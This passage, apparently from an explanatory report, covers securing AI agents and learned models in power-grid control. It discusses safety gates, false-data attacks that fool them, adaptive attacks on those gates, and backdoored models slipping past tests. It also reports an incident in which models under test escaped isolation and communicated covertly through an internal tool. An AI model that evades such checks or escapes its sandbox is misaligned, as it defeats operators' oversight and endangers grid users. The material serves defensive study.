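Shared evidence is data that both a model and the check on that model rely on. In the second row of the table above, the agent and the gate both rely on a load reading of 115 MW when the town really draws 150 MW. If the attacker has scaled down the other readings to match, bad-data detection raises no alarm either.

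The gate's arithmetic is right, and a stricter or more powerful calculation with the same input would give the same answer. An independent reading at bus 3 would expose the attack. The town's electricity meters, for example, may report through a separate network that the attacker doesn't control. If their total comes to 150 MW after allowing for losses, the gate can repeat its calculation with that figure and reject the command.

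Lin and colleagues took a similar precaution in 2016. They placed monitoring software in each substation to collect readings directly from the sensors and compare them with what arrived at the control centre. This exposes readings that an attacker alters on the way, but it relies on the sensors' original readings being correct.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers, two of whom must approve an action. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved 97.3 per cent of unsafe actions. Labelling them as different models reduced this only to 96.8 per cent, while giving them separate routes to the evidence reduced it to 6.72 per cent. The researchers programmed these failures, so the figures illustrate the logic and don't measure real models. *Engineering Reliable Commit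 Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a related proof: a program that receives only the reviewers' reports cannot determine whether they are independent or all repeat one source. The panel of different models might have protected the simulated nuclear plant, but it would have the same weakness if someone falsified the plant's readings.

### The 123-bus experiment

In the November 2026 study that also put solar plants' requests to Claude models, Xia measured how much independent readings help. Solar plants raise the voltage of the lines they feed, so operators sometimes limit their output. A request to produce more is safe if every voltage stays at or below 1.05 times its nominal value. To make the test hard, Xia used 1,654 requests that would all leave the voltage close to this limit.

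Xia also kept the real grid separate from the operator's model of it, unlike in the main TwinGridShield test. A hidden simulation determined whether each request was actually safe, while the gates received only readings and records. The attacker knew the operator's model and controlled all the data from the solar plants, which reached the operator through cloud services. Few other meters check the plants' data, so state estimation follows that data closely. In the median case, the attack raised the bad-data test's sum by 0.9, far less than the rise of about 30 needed to trigger an alarm.

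The table compares several gates. The first column of figures comes from 147 unsafe requests under this attack.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network calculation with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the solar plants' cloud services again | 94% | 3% |
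| Compares customers' meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates the voltage from customers' meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, with a partial trial of the action | 3.1% | 22% |

The ordinary gate was accurate without an attack, approving only 3 per cent of unsafe requests, but under attack it approved 95 per cent. A larger safety margin reduced unsafe approvals only when it also blocked most or all of the safe requests. Querying the solar plants a second time returned the same false data.

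The best gates read the voltage at up to four customers' meters, y, and add the rise that the action should cause there, Δv. They approve the request only if

y + Δv ≤ 1.05

Suppose the falsified estimate puts the current voltage at 1.030, a customer's meter reads 1.043, and the action is predicted to add 0.012. The ordinary gate uses the estimate, calculates 1.042 and allows the action, while the independent gate uses the meter, calculates 1.055 and blocks it. If the attack has not affected the meter, the voltage there can exceed the limit by at most the meter's error plus the error in the predicted rise.

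Comparing the meter reading with the estimate is much less effective, because the attacker can keep the difference small enough to look like meter error. The gate picks the meters where the action should raise the voltage most. When it instead picked those with the highest estimated voltages, the attacker could steer it away from the location of the problem, and unsafe approvals rose from 3.2 to 15 per cent.

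Refusing more than a fifth of safe requests would be a serious drawback in daily use, but every safe request in the test was within 1 per cent of the limit, and most of those refused were even closer. Without the trial step, the gate refused 56 per cent of safe requests within 0.25 per cent of the limit, but only 1 per cent of those between 0.75 and 1 per cent away. A utility could therefore reserve the extra check for requests near the limit. It could also adjust the number of meters. Going from one meter to sixteen cut the share of unsafe requests let through from 19 to 0.2 per cent, but raised the share of safe requests refused from 11 to 37 per cent. Reading the meters on demand takes minutes, so the method is too slow for fast control.

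An operator could instead feed the extra readings into state estimation, which is designed to combine data, but in Xia's test this stopped fewer unsafe requests than the direct check. With the gates adjusted to refuse similar numbers of safe requests, the one using state estimation approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests, against 8 per cent for the direct check. The accurate readings were outnumbered by false ones and moved the estimate only about 16 per cent of the way back to the truth. If an attacker reported the town's load as 110 MW, a correction of that size would raise the estimate to about 116 MW, and the gate would still allow line 1–2 to open. Giving the solar plants' data much less weight cut unsafe approvals to about 10 per cent, but the operator would have to know in advance which source to distrust.

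### Attackers who know the gate

Xia next designed attacks that exposed a flaw in the independent gate itself. The gate read the present voltage from trustworthy meters, but it used the solar plants' own data to predict how much the voltage would rise. Suppose a 500 kW plant is producing 100 kW and submits a request to add 300 kW. If it falsely reports that it is already producing 450 kW, the gate calculates that the plant can add only 50 kW before reaching capacity, and so predicts a sixth of the true increase in output. With this trick, attackers got 87 per cent of unsafe requests through.

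The fix was to start the calculation from the operator's last output limit for the plant, which the attacker can't falsify. On a new set of 143 unsafe requests, adapted attacks then got 20 per cent past the independent gate and 78 per cent past the gate that fed the same meters into state estimation. Attacks aimed at the ordinary gate had got 11 per cent of the same requests past the independent one. The attacks that still worked exploited smaller distortions, such as the way inverters change their behaviour at certain voltages. Xia's attacker chose from 18 prepared attacks for each request, so a more inventive attacker might do better.

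Wrong records were a problem even without an attacker. Distribution lines usually have three live conductors, called phases, and a small solar plant may connect to only one. If the records list the wrong phase, the gate predicts the voltage rise on the wrong phase. In such cases, the ordinary gate approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 12 per cent. The customers' meters were independent of the attacker's data, but they were less help here because each meter's phase was listed in the same operator records, which could be wrong.

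In the trial step, the operator applies a quarter or half of the requested change and compares the actual voltage rise with the predicted one. When phase records were wrong, this cut unsafe approvals from 28 to 12 per cent. It added almost no protection against false data, because the predicted rise was usually right and the starting voltage was wrong.

### Whether to make the gate compulsory

When Xia applied the independent gate to the Claude models' decisions, the gate stopped every unsafe approval that the planted note had caused. None of the 261 unsafe requests in the false-data tests led to a violation.

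Xia then offered the gate to two of the models as a tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in 93 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Making the gate compulsory did not reduce violations. Haiku's went from 10 to 12 and Sonnet's from 11 to 14, differences that chance could explain. Nearly all of these violations came from requests that the gate had wrongly approved, mostly because of incorrect phase records.

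A simple program that trusted the estimate and never called the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was optional. It caused none when the gate was compulsory, because the system refused everything it submitted. A utility can't be sure that its next model, or its present one after a hostile message, will be as careful as Haiku and Sonnet were. The requirement reduced the safe solar output that Haiku and Sonnet released by only 5 and 2 percentage points, respectively.

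## Extending industrial security practice to learned components

A safety gate checks one command at a time, so a utility also needs to track which models it runs, control who can change them and plan for when one fails. Utilities already have procedures for doing this with relays and RTUs. They can extend most of these procedures to learned components, and recovery after an attack needs the largest additions.

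### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published voluntary principles for integrating AI into operational technology. According to the summary in NSA (2025), owners should use AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, push data out to a separate AI system where appropriate, involve a person in critical decisions and build in fail-safes.

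The agencies want owners to check first whether an established tool would meet their needs. Their hypothetical example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its owner sets targets in advance, including 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, and limits how much network bandwidth the system may use. The owner can later use these numbers to judge whether the system is still worth its risks.

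CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners are strictest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because such models can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means physical safety, so the advice applies to a language model deciding whether to override a shutdown, but not to one reviewing outage requests. Models have improved since that advice, but even Claude Opus 5.5, which had no failures on Xia's 29 unsafe requests, could have a true failure rate of up to about 10 per cent, which is far too high for a function that protects lives.

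For other AI that acts on equipment, the agencies advise limiting active control without a person involved, because problems can grow before operators notice them. If a learned component changes control settings itself, they suggest bringing in a person when a value crosses a safety threshold, a separate sensor gives a conflicting reading, or the equipment changes state. Under that advice, an autopilot like Swissgrid's could keep buying control energy by itself but call in an operator when its purchases exceeded a set amount.

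### Asset inventory

Conventional inventories list devices and software versions. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), a review of whether the CIP standards keep up with threats, found persistent gaps even in these inventories. It warned that monitoring tools can produce many ambiguous alerts when nobody knows which equipment and traffic belong on a network.

Learned components are easier to miss than conventional ones. Some suppliers now build AI into OT devices, and these devices may need an internet connection to work. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, notes that a vendor may also switch on an AI feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier.

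The agencies recommend listing AI components together with everything that relies on them. On the three-bus grid, the entry for the demand forecaster would name the temperature feed, the archive of past demand and the dispatch program that uses the forecasts. The forecaster sends no commands, so if the entry left out the dispatch program, the utility might treat the forecaster as office software. But a low forecast can leave the plant beside the town switched off.

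The inventory should also show where many sites share a model. In 2026, auditors from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, found outside companies and affiliates controlling several operators' generators from one point. Together the generators met the criteria for medium-impact protection, but each operator had rated itself low-impact, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. A shared model creates a similar problem. If one vendor's model controls 40 batteries of 5 MW each, a bad update affects 200 MW at once.

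### Supplier requirements

Utilities already ask suppliers to report vulnerabilities and provide patches. For AI products, the agencies add a list of software components, the models' origins, and a policy on whether the vendor may train on the utility's data. The policy matters because a model's weights can retain patterns from old voltage readings even after the utility deletes those readings from its archive.

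When a model runs in a vendor's cloud, the utility needs the vendor's help to collect evidence of the model's security. The law firm Morgan Lewis's article *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) suggests that contracts may need to include audit rights, log retention, incident notices, subcontractor oversight and disclosure of changes. Without such terms, a utility might be unable to prove to a regulator that a service is well protected, even if it is.

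The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is preparing templates for vendors and utilities to document an AI system's risks. The templates are part of a project called SAFERai.power, whose founding members include NERC, PJM and Duke Energy, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. A completed template is still the supplier's own account, and NERC has separately recommended guidance on how to check suppliers' answers.

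### Segmentation

If a cloud forecasting service can log in to a utility's data archive, an intruder at the vendor could use the same login. The agencies prefer that the utility push the data out. A computer on the OT network sends readings to an outside server, where the vendor collects them, and a firewall blocks all connections into the OT network. For data that continues to business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfer through a staging area that the utility audits.

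A one-way outbound data link works well for a model that gives maintenance advice to a person. A demand forecast, however, has to return to the control network because dispatch uses it. The utility can keep the return path narrow by fetching one file a day and accepting only 96 numbers between 0 and 250 MW. An intruder can't log in through such a file, but a forecast altered from 195 MW to 165 MW would pass the format check, and dispatch would use it.

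Agents that can run programs are harder to confine. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got around their isolation and ran code on systems at another company, Hugging Face. According to Ampyx Cyber's account of OpenAI's incident report, the models also used an internal package-management tool to communicate with one another. The incident did not involve a utility, but a grid agent might also find a path through an approved service that nobody regarded as a communication channel.

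The readings need protection before they reach any model. NERC's current standard for protecting data in transit covers only links between control centres. Readings from power plants and substations often travel unencrypted over circuits leased from telecommunications companies. NERC has recommended studying how to extend the protection to these readings.

### Identity and access

If an agent uses the account of the operator who started it and opens line 1–2, the operator's name appears in the log, and investigators can't tell whether a person or the agent made the decision. The agent also has all the operator's permissions, including some its task doesn't require. The agencies therefore recommend logging AI actions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines.

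In a report released on 13 October 2026, FERC's auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks subject to the CIP standards. Utilities generally controlled the tools but managed the tools' access in different ways, Ampyx Cyber reports. Retraining can change what a model does without changing its account, a complication that staff accounts don't have. A utility could tie each permission to an approved version of the model and require new approval after an update.

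Devices that supply data need identities too. Grid-Guard, a design by Rashid and colleagues for a transmission operator that uses AI in the cloud, gives each RTU and meter gateway a short-lived cryptographic credential and sets aside any reading that arrives without a valid one. This is an example of zero trust, the principle that a device should not be trusted just because it is on an internal network. A compromised RTU can still send false readings until its credential expires or is revoked.

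### Change management

Ampyx Cyber warns that a vendor's model update can change an AI tool's behaviour without changing anything in the baseline that the CIP standards require. A new data source, an edited prompt or a new permission can also change what the tool does.

A utility could add a baseline of behaviour, a fixed set of test inputs with approved outputs. For the toy forecaster, the outputs at 20, 30 and 35 °C are 150, 180 and 195 MW. If the vendor changed the temperature weight from 3 to 2.8, the outputs would become 146, 174 and 188 MW, and the utility would detect the change. A language model's answers can vary between runs, so its baseline would be a rate, such as the share of unsafe requests it refuses over several hundred trials. A backdoored model would still pass unless a test contained the trigger.

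The criteria for approval also change to include robustness. Grid-Guard compares each new model with the one in service on both ordinary data and adversarial inputs. It automatically rejects a new model that is more accurate but less robust, even though an engineer who looked only at forecast errors would approve it.

Frequent retraining makes learned components harder to secure. The agencies recommend updating models with new OT data, which reduces drift. But someone has to test and approve each update, and each one is another opportunity for falsified readings to enter the model. A utility that retrains every day would need automated approval tests, and it would have to protect those tests too.

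### Monitoring

Conventional monitoring looks for intruders and faulty equipment. For a learned component, the agencies also recommend logging inputs and outputs with timestamps and watching for outputs outside their normal range. For a language-model agent, Ampyx Cyber recommends also logging prompts, tool calls, changes in privileges and outgoing messages. Investigators need these records because they can't tell from the weights alone why an agent proposed a particular command.

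The agencies also tell owners to compare false alarms with the number of real problems they expect. Let p be the share of forecasts that an attacker has tampered with, d the share of those that a detector catches and f its false-alarm rate on the rest. The probability that an alarm is real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

A forecaster that runs every 15 minutes produces 35,040 forecasts a year. Suppose an attacker tampers with ten of them, and a detector catches 90 per cent of tampered forecasts but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of sound ones. Operators would receive about nine real alarms and 350 false ones, so only one alarm in 40 would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would leave about four false alarms a year. Operators could investigate all of those, but few published detectors for forecasting data approach that rate without missing most attacks.

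### Incident response and recovery

Utilities already have response plans for isolating a computer and restoring its software. The agencies want these plans to cover attacks on AI systems as well, and to include steps for bypassing or replacing one that has failed. Responders also have to find out whether the attacker changed the model, its input or its instructions, because restoring an earlier model would not correct a falsified temperature feed, for example.

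Deciding which old model to trust can take much longer than copying it back, which takes minutes. Suppose the utility retrains the forecaster for bus 3 on the first of each month, using the previous 24 months of readings. In August it discovers that an intruder has been falsifying the town's demand data since mid-April. The May through August versions all learned from false readings, so the April version is the latest that might be sound.

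If a data centre drawing a constant 20 MW opened beside the town in June, the April model doesn't account for it. On a 35 °C day, the model predicts 195 MW of demand and dispatch takes 15 MW from the plant beside the town. Real demand is 215 MW, so the other 200 MW comes from bus 1 and line 1–3 carries 133 MW, above its 120 MW rating. Engineers would have to add 20 MW to the forecasts by hand until they could retrain the model.

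Engineers need sound data to retrain the model. False readings left in the archive will stay in the 24-month training window for two years after the intruder has gone. Engineers can compare the archived demand with flows measured at the substation or with billing meters, and remove the periods where they disagree. This helps only if the attacker did not falsify both sources.

The estimated date of the intrusion may also be wrong. At the Polish heat plant, resetting the controllers erased logs that investigators needed. If the intruder in this example had started in February, the April model would be unsound as well. Restoring an older version lowers that risk, but the older model is more out of date. If a dishonest supplier planted a backdoor before the first approval, none of the stored versions is safe.

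A utility can make recovery easier by storing more than the model file. Grid-Guard records who signed each version, when, which automated build produced it and how it scored on accuracy and robustness. A recovery team would also want the exact training data, code, prompts and settings to rebuild the model without any suspect readings. If a vendor trained the model, the utility needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep and share these records.

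### Running without the model

Fallback control is the conventional automatic or manual operation that takes over when an operator switches off or distrusts a learned component. The agencies recommend setting the thresholds for switching to it in advance, so that nobody has to argue about them during an emergency. Suitable arrangements depend on how quickly the grid needs a response, as these examples show.

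| Learned component | Reason to switch | Possible fallback | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster | No valid forecast an hour before the plant beside the town must run | Last week's demand, adjusted for temperature, plus a margin | Higher generation costs |
| Topology agent | Proposal fails a check or arrives too late | Leave the lines as they are while an operator runs a power-flow study | Slower relief of overloads |
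| Frequency-control assistant | Answer takes longer than the control loop allows | Governors and conventional automatic generation control | Less precise or more expensive balancing |
| Learned inverter controller | Output leaves fixed limits | Fixed settings inside the inverter | Less output or poorer voltage control |

An attacker can disable a model by slowing it down, without altering its answers. Grid-Guard describes a hypothetical attack in which computationally demanding queries raise a model's response time to 340 milliseconds. Rashid and colleagues allow 400 milliseconds for a round of automatic generation control, half for the model and half for network delay and the equipment's response. If the model exceeds 200 milliseconds, the system disconnects it from the control loop and leaves frequency regulation to droop control at the power plants. Violations within a 90-second period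 trigger the escalation procedure and the utility's incident-response plan.

Under droop control, each governor adds power in proportion to the fall in frequency. With a droop setting R, the frequency settles at a deviation of

Δf = −R f₀ ΔP / P

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power and P the combined capacity of the responding generators. Suppose a 60-hertz grid has 10,000 MW of such generators with a 5 per cent droop setting, and loses 800 MW. Ignoring any change in demand, the frequency settles 0.24 hertz low, at 59.76 hertz. Governors cannot bring it back to 60, because they supply the extra power only while the frequency stays low. A complete fallback therefore also needs conventional automatic generation control or an operator to raise the generators' set-points.

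A late answer can do harm if the system still acts on it, because power flows may have changed since the agent chose the action. The control system should discard answers that miss their deadline, and the safety gate should check each command against the grid's state at the moment of release.

Handing control from the model to the fallback program can also cause a sudden change in output. If the model has raised the plant beside the town to 30 MW and the fallback program starts from a default of zero, the handover pushes 30 MW back onto the lines from bus 1. Engineers avoid such jumps by having the fallback program track the plant's output while it is on standby. They also need to set a minimum time before control returns to the model, or control could switch back and forth every few seconds.

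Fallback control fails if it relies on the same false readings that caused the model's error. Operators would then need another source of information, such as a crew at the substation.

### Keeping manual skills

The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. They recommend training people to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own sight and hearing. They also want written procedures for when the output is wrong.

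Manual review requires enough staff as well as the right skills. One reviewer could not check by hand all the outage requests that CAISO's agents process in a night. A utility that had cut its review staff could not return to manual review the next morning, and would have to postpone some maintenance. A regular exercise with the AI switched off would show how much work the remaining staff can handle and give them practice under normal conditions.

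### Grid-Guard and the CIP standards

Rashid and colleagues designed Grid-Guard to satisfy several AI security frameworks and NERC's CIP standards with one set of controls. In a paper exercise, they worked through a three-part attack. A compromised remote terminal unit reports a 0.6-hertz drop in frequency, computationally heavy queries slow the model, and a dispatch agent working from distorted forecasts bids $9,000 per megawatt-hour when the market price is $42.

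The design rejects the frequency reading partly because it contradicts the physics of the grid. The paper prints a simplified formula that relates a power imbalance to a frequency deviation. The standard swing equation gives the rate of change instead:

df/dt = f₀(Pₘ − Pₑ) / (2HS)

Here Pₘ is the mechanical power driving the generators, Pₑ is the electrical power they deliver, and S is their combined rating. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply their rated power. For a 60-hertz grid with S = 10,000 MVA and H = 5 seconds, a sudden shortfall of 800 MW makes the frequency fall at 0.48 hertz per second. If no governor responded, the frequency would fall by 0.6 hertz in 1.25 seconds.

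A real drop of that size would appear on sensors across the grid. In the scenario, the reference sensors show a change of less than 0.05 hertz, which exposes the false reading. Like the customers' meters in Xia's experiment, the reference sensors provide an independent check, but an attacker who also controlled them could defeat it. The utility would also need an up-to-date estimate of the inertia H, which changes as solar plants without spinning machinery replace turbines.

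A separate program with fixed rules stops the $9,000 bid. It limits the agent to five signals a minute and to bids of at most $48.30, which is 15 per cent above the average price of the past hour. If the program fails, it blocks every action. But prices can rise by far more than 15 per cent in a genuine shortage, and the limit would then block a purchase that the grid needed.

Rashid and colleagues match each control with CIP standards, including these:

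| Threat | Grid-Guard's control | Matching CIP standards |
|---|---|---|
| False readings | Device credentials and the frequency check | CIP-005 (network perimeter), CIP-007 (system security), CIP-015 (internal monitoring) |
| Replaced model | Signatures and a write-once registry | CIP-010 (configuration changes), CIP-013 (supply chain) |
| Slow model | Time limit and fallback | CIP-008 (incident response), CIP-009 (recovery), CIP-014 (physical security) |
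| Misled agent | Fixed limits on bids and signals | CIP-003 (security management), CIP-005, CIP-007 |

The mapping can help a utility find existing procedures where it could add AI controls, but it doesn't establish compliance. At least one entry looks mistaken, because CIP-014 concerns physical attacks on substations, not slow software. According to a commentary on Energy Central, nearly all the CIP standards predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it. A utility could therefore meet these standards without checking frequency readings against physics or setting a time limit for a model.

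Grid-Guard also has not been built. Rashid and colleagues wrote the attack to match their layers of defence, so it's unsurprising that every layer works. Tests of a prototype would have to show that 200 milliseconds is achievable, that the rules seldom block legitimate actions and that an attacker who knows the limits can't do serious damage within them.

### What utilities must do and what they may do

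Few binding rules deal with learned components as such. In the United States, the position in late 2026 is as follows.

| Measure | Legal force | Effect on learned components |
|---|---|---|
| CIP standards already in effect | Binding on owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | General rules for the control systems and data a model can reach |
| Revisions approved in March 2026 | Binding from their effective dates | More flexible use of shared computers; stronger protection for low-impact systems |
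| NERC's "100-series" standards | Proposal | Would suit cloud services and other new technology better |
| Executive order of August 2026 | Gives the Energy Department powers over certain foreign equipment | Also reaches associated software, digital services and remote access |
| Joint guidance of the nine agencies | Voluntary | Specific advice on AI in OT |
| SAFERai.power | Voluntary | Common risk assessments for AI in utilities |

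The March 2026 decisions mostly concern the computers and networks around a model. FERC (2026) approved 11 revised standards that let utilities use virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several separate virtual machines. A second rule adds password protections for remote users and intrusion detection at low-impact sites, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. FERC also made part of Grid-Guard's mapping out of date. The mapping cites CIP-003-10, which FERC approved, but the second rule approved the version that will replace it.

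The 100-series could change more. The existing standards assume that a utility owns and controls the hardware. Under the proposal, a utility could choose, system by system, between the existing standards and new ones that state the security result to achieve. One possible objective, according to Morgan Lewis, is to protect configurations that affect security. A utility could reasonably include a model's version, prompt and data sources in such a configuration. But a broad objective leaves more room for dispute in an audit, and the utility would have to justify its choices. NERC has made the project a high priority and aims to finish it by the end of 2027.

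NERC has not proposed a standard specifically for AI. Its roadmap ranked attacks on AI tools 21st of 22 risks, scoring them 4.5, compared with 10.3 for supply-chain attacks. Its example was a poisoned dataset that makes automatic voltage equipment swing back and forth until customers lose power. The roadmap matched this risk with only one improvement, more focused incident-response plans, although change management and supplier checks are also relevant to poisoned models.

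The low rank partly reflects NERC's scoring method, which counted past incidents and known attackers' techniques towards likelihood, so a new kind of attack starts with a low score. The method is sensible for allocating money among today's risks, and supply-chain attacks and stolen passwords have caused more damage. It is a weaker guide to the risks of components that utilities are only now beginning to give control over equipment. NERC advises reading the scores as broad categories rather than precise ranks.

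The executive order lets the Energy Department prohibit certain foreign-produced grid equipment or attach conditions to its use. National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) explains that these powers apply where the equipment has links to designated foreign entities and presents a listed security risk. The powers could cover an AI model supplied inside such equipment. It is less clear whether they would cover a foreign model that a utility downloads separately, and in September the department was still asking for comments on the rules' scope.

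International standards for AI offer limited help because, as the nine agencies note, most were written for office systems. The agencies direct owners to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and three documents from the European standards body ETSI, and tell them to judge how well the advice fits their equipment. NERC used NIST's guides and IEC 62443 as benchmarks for its roadmap, but the resulting priorities were mostly conventional, including stronger logins at low-impact sites.

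### Federal test programmes

The US Department of Energy is building facilities to test models before utilities rely on them. In April 2026, its cybersecurity office (CESER) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed. Utilities and vendors upload a model and choose adversarial tests for it. According to CESER (2026), the results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal confidential data, and how it performs after a failure or compromise. A utility could use these results to choose the more robust of two forecasting models with similar accuracy.

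The testbed supports a wider programme described in CESER's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*. One part deals with attackers who use AI, another develops AI for defence, and a third aims to harden the AI that operates, controls or defends energy systems.

A utility that rents a hosted model has no file to upload for testing, so it would need the vendor to take part. Tests on an uploaded model also don't cover the utility's own readings, network records and command links. A utility could test those by following the nine agencies' advice to start on dedicated test equipment and then add real controllers, before letting the model influence the live grid.

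## How AI-specific attacks compare with conventional ones

An intruder who wants to overload line 1–3 can log in and open line 1–2, or can lower the demand forecast and wait for a hot day. The first attack is conventional, while the second is AI-specific because it works through a learned component. An attack that uses AI only as a tool is still conventional. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) similarly separates hostile uses of AI from attacks against AI, and has further categories for compromise of the AI software supply chain and for unintentional failures.

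| | Conventional attack | AI-specific attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A login, network route or exposed device that leads to the equipment | Sometimes the same; sometimes only a document, vendor's update or outside data feed that the component uses |
| Knowledge needed | How the process works and which device controls what | How the component responds to its input, and which wrong decision would do harm |
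| Visibility | Equipment stops or moves, though false readings can hide this for a time | Output often looks plausible, and the command and its sender may pass every check |
| Speed | Seconds once the attacker has control, often after months of preparation | One control cycle if an agent acts alone; months if the attacker must wait for the right conditions |
| Sites affected | Often one at a time; many if they share a device, contractor or cloud platform | One for a local input; potentially every user of a tampered model |
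| Attribution | Malware, servers and login records give investigators leads | Harder when the attack looks like a bad forecast, a wrong record or a model's own mistake |
| Recovery | Restore programs and replace broken hardware | Hardware usually survives, but finding a model and data to trust can take longer |

### Hidden attacks and doubtful causes

Conventional attackers can also hide what they do. *Hacking the Grid* (Zonouz, 2026) describes malware that replaces operators' commands on a compromised controller and sends back the readings a healthy grid would produce. But if the malware opens a breaker, a crew sent to the substation will find it open. A falsified forecast may leave no such physical evidence. Suppose the forecaster for bus 3 has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 8 MW. Without any attack, about one forecast in 110 will be at least 19 MW too low, so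 a single error of that size doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the forecast.

Xia points out that a malicious change to a network record and a clerical mistake look identical in the evidence, so a safety gate has to handle both. The gate can do this without identifying the cause, but a government deciding whether to retaliate needs to know whether there was an attack. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* argues that fear of retaliation or escalation strongly deters leading states from large grid attacks outside active conflicts. An attack that looks like a forecasting error might weaken this deterrent, although this is an inference that no known case supports. Such an attack would appeal less to activists, who usually want publicity.

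An AI-specific attack can be easier to recover from than a conventional one because operators can switch off a forecaster and use last week's demand instead, at some extra cost. If a conventional attack stops a remote terminal unit (RTU) from starting, they can't use it to control the substation remotely. Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) warn in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* that many plants run control devices that are no longer sold and keep only a few spares. If an attacker destroys most devices of one type, engineers may need weeks or months to design, test and install replacements. Recovering an AI component takes longer when nobody knows which stored version is sound, or when the utility no longer has a working fallback.

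### The sceptical case

An intruder who can replace a model in the control room, or falsify the readings it uses, can often send commands directly. Malware on the RTU at bus 1 could lower the reading on line 1–3, but it could also open line 1–2. Attacking through the forecaster adds a step that may fail, and the attacker has to wait until demand is high enough for the error to matter.

Attackers also have little reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works. Ginter and colleagues argue that even states use the cheapest tools that achieve their aim, because once an expensive tool appears, defenders start to detect it and patch against it. They found no disclosures in 2025 of new attack tools for industrial control systems. Their report comes from the incident database ICS STRIVE and Waterfall, a company that sells hardware barriers for industrial networks.

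The attacks on European supermarkets in October and November 2026 fit this argument. Attackers remotely warmed fridges and freezers in several countries, and one Swedish shop found its equipment set to 50 °C. According to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), experts blamed internet-facing controllers, outdated software and weak or default passwords, and found no evidence that AI was involved.

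Protective relays limit the damage from both AI-specific and conventional attacks. A false forecast doesn't change a relay's settings, so the relay will still disconnect a line that carries too much current for too long. This protects the line, but the town it supplies can lose power. Relays also don't stop an attack from making the schedule more expensive, which was the main harm in many of the forecasting experiments.

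The case for scepticism about AI-specific attacks is strong when an attacker already controls operational equipment, because such an attacker would rarely need to target a machine-learning component to cause an outage. They might still target one to avoid notice.

### Attackers who cannot send commands

The argument is weaker where an attacker can influence a learned component without access to the equipment. A contractor who adds a note to a work order normally has no SCADA login, but if an AI agent with permission to switch lines reads the note, it could issue a command as a result.

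Vendor updates are another route of attack, though malicious updates predate AI. T&D World's *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For* reports that AI reaches rural cooperatives and smaller utilities inside ordinary software updates, with no guidance on how to secure it, while large utilities have teams to evaluate such updates. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, quotes the acting US undersecretary of energy, Alexander Fitzsimmons, on municipal utilities that have one person working on IT and serve military bases.

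Attacks on cloud data feeds are only partly specific to AI. In Xia's simulated network, when a typical solar plant's reported power changes, only about 1 per cent of the change appears in that reading's residual, the gap between the reported and estimated values. An attacker who controls the plants' cloud data can therefore distort the operator's view of the grid without compromising SCADA. This would also deceive a human operator, because state estimation doesn't use machine learning. An AI agent makes the attack worse mainly by acting on the false data without human review. If the same cloud account can also send commands to the plants, the attacker can control them directly without deceiving anyone.

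Much of the risk therefore comes from older methods, such as false data injection, stolen passwords and malicious updates, used against learned components. The clearest new risks are that ordinary text can lead to a command, and that nobody can inspect a model's weights the way an engineer inspects a control program. The risk from text depends heavily on what utilities allow AI agents to do. If an email could make an agent disconnect a power line, email would become one of the cheap tools that Ginter and colleagues expect attackers to prefer.

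### One supplier, many sites

In 2025 the security company Forescout disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in products from three solar manufacturers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some could have let an attacker take over a whole fleet of inverters and switch them on and off together. The flaws, which the manufacturers have since fixed, were conventional, but they show how a shared platform can expose thousands of small devices to a single attack. Of 93 older solar vulnerabilities that Forescout catalogued, 38 per cent affected monitoring devices and 25 per cent cloud systems, while only 15 per cent directly affected inverters.

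Forescout cites earlier research that an attacker would need to control 4.5 GW to push the European grid's frequency down to 49 hertz, at which operators must disconnect some customers to protect the rest. Europe has about 270 GW of solar capacity, so the attacker would need to control 1.7 per cent of it if the panels were at full output, or 3.3 per cent at half output. Switching panels off at night would have no effect. The effect also depends on how much reserve power the grid has and how quickly it responds.

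A shared forecasting model could produce an error of similar size. If every solar plant in Europe were at full output and one model overestimated their combined output by 2 per cent, the shortfall would be 5.4 GW. But a forecast error usually develops over hours, and operators can call on reserves as it grows, whereas they have only seconds to respond to a sudden loss of 4.5 GW. A shared model that controls inverters directly would be closer to Forescout's case than one that only forecasts.

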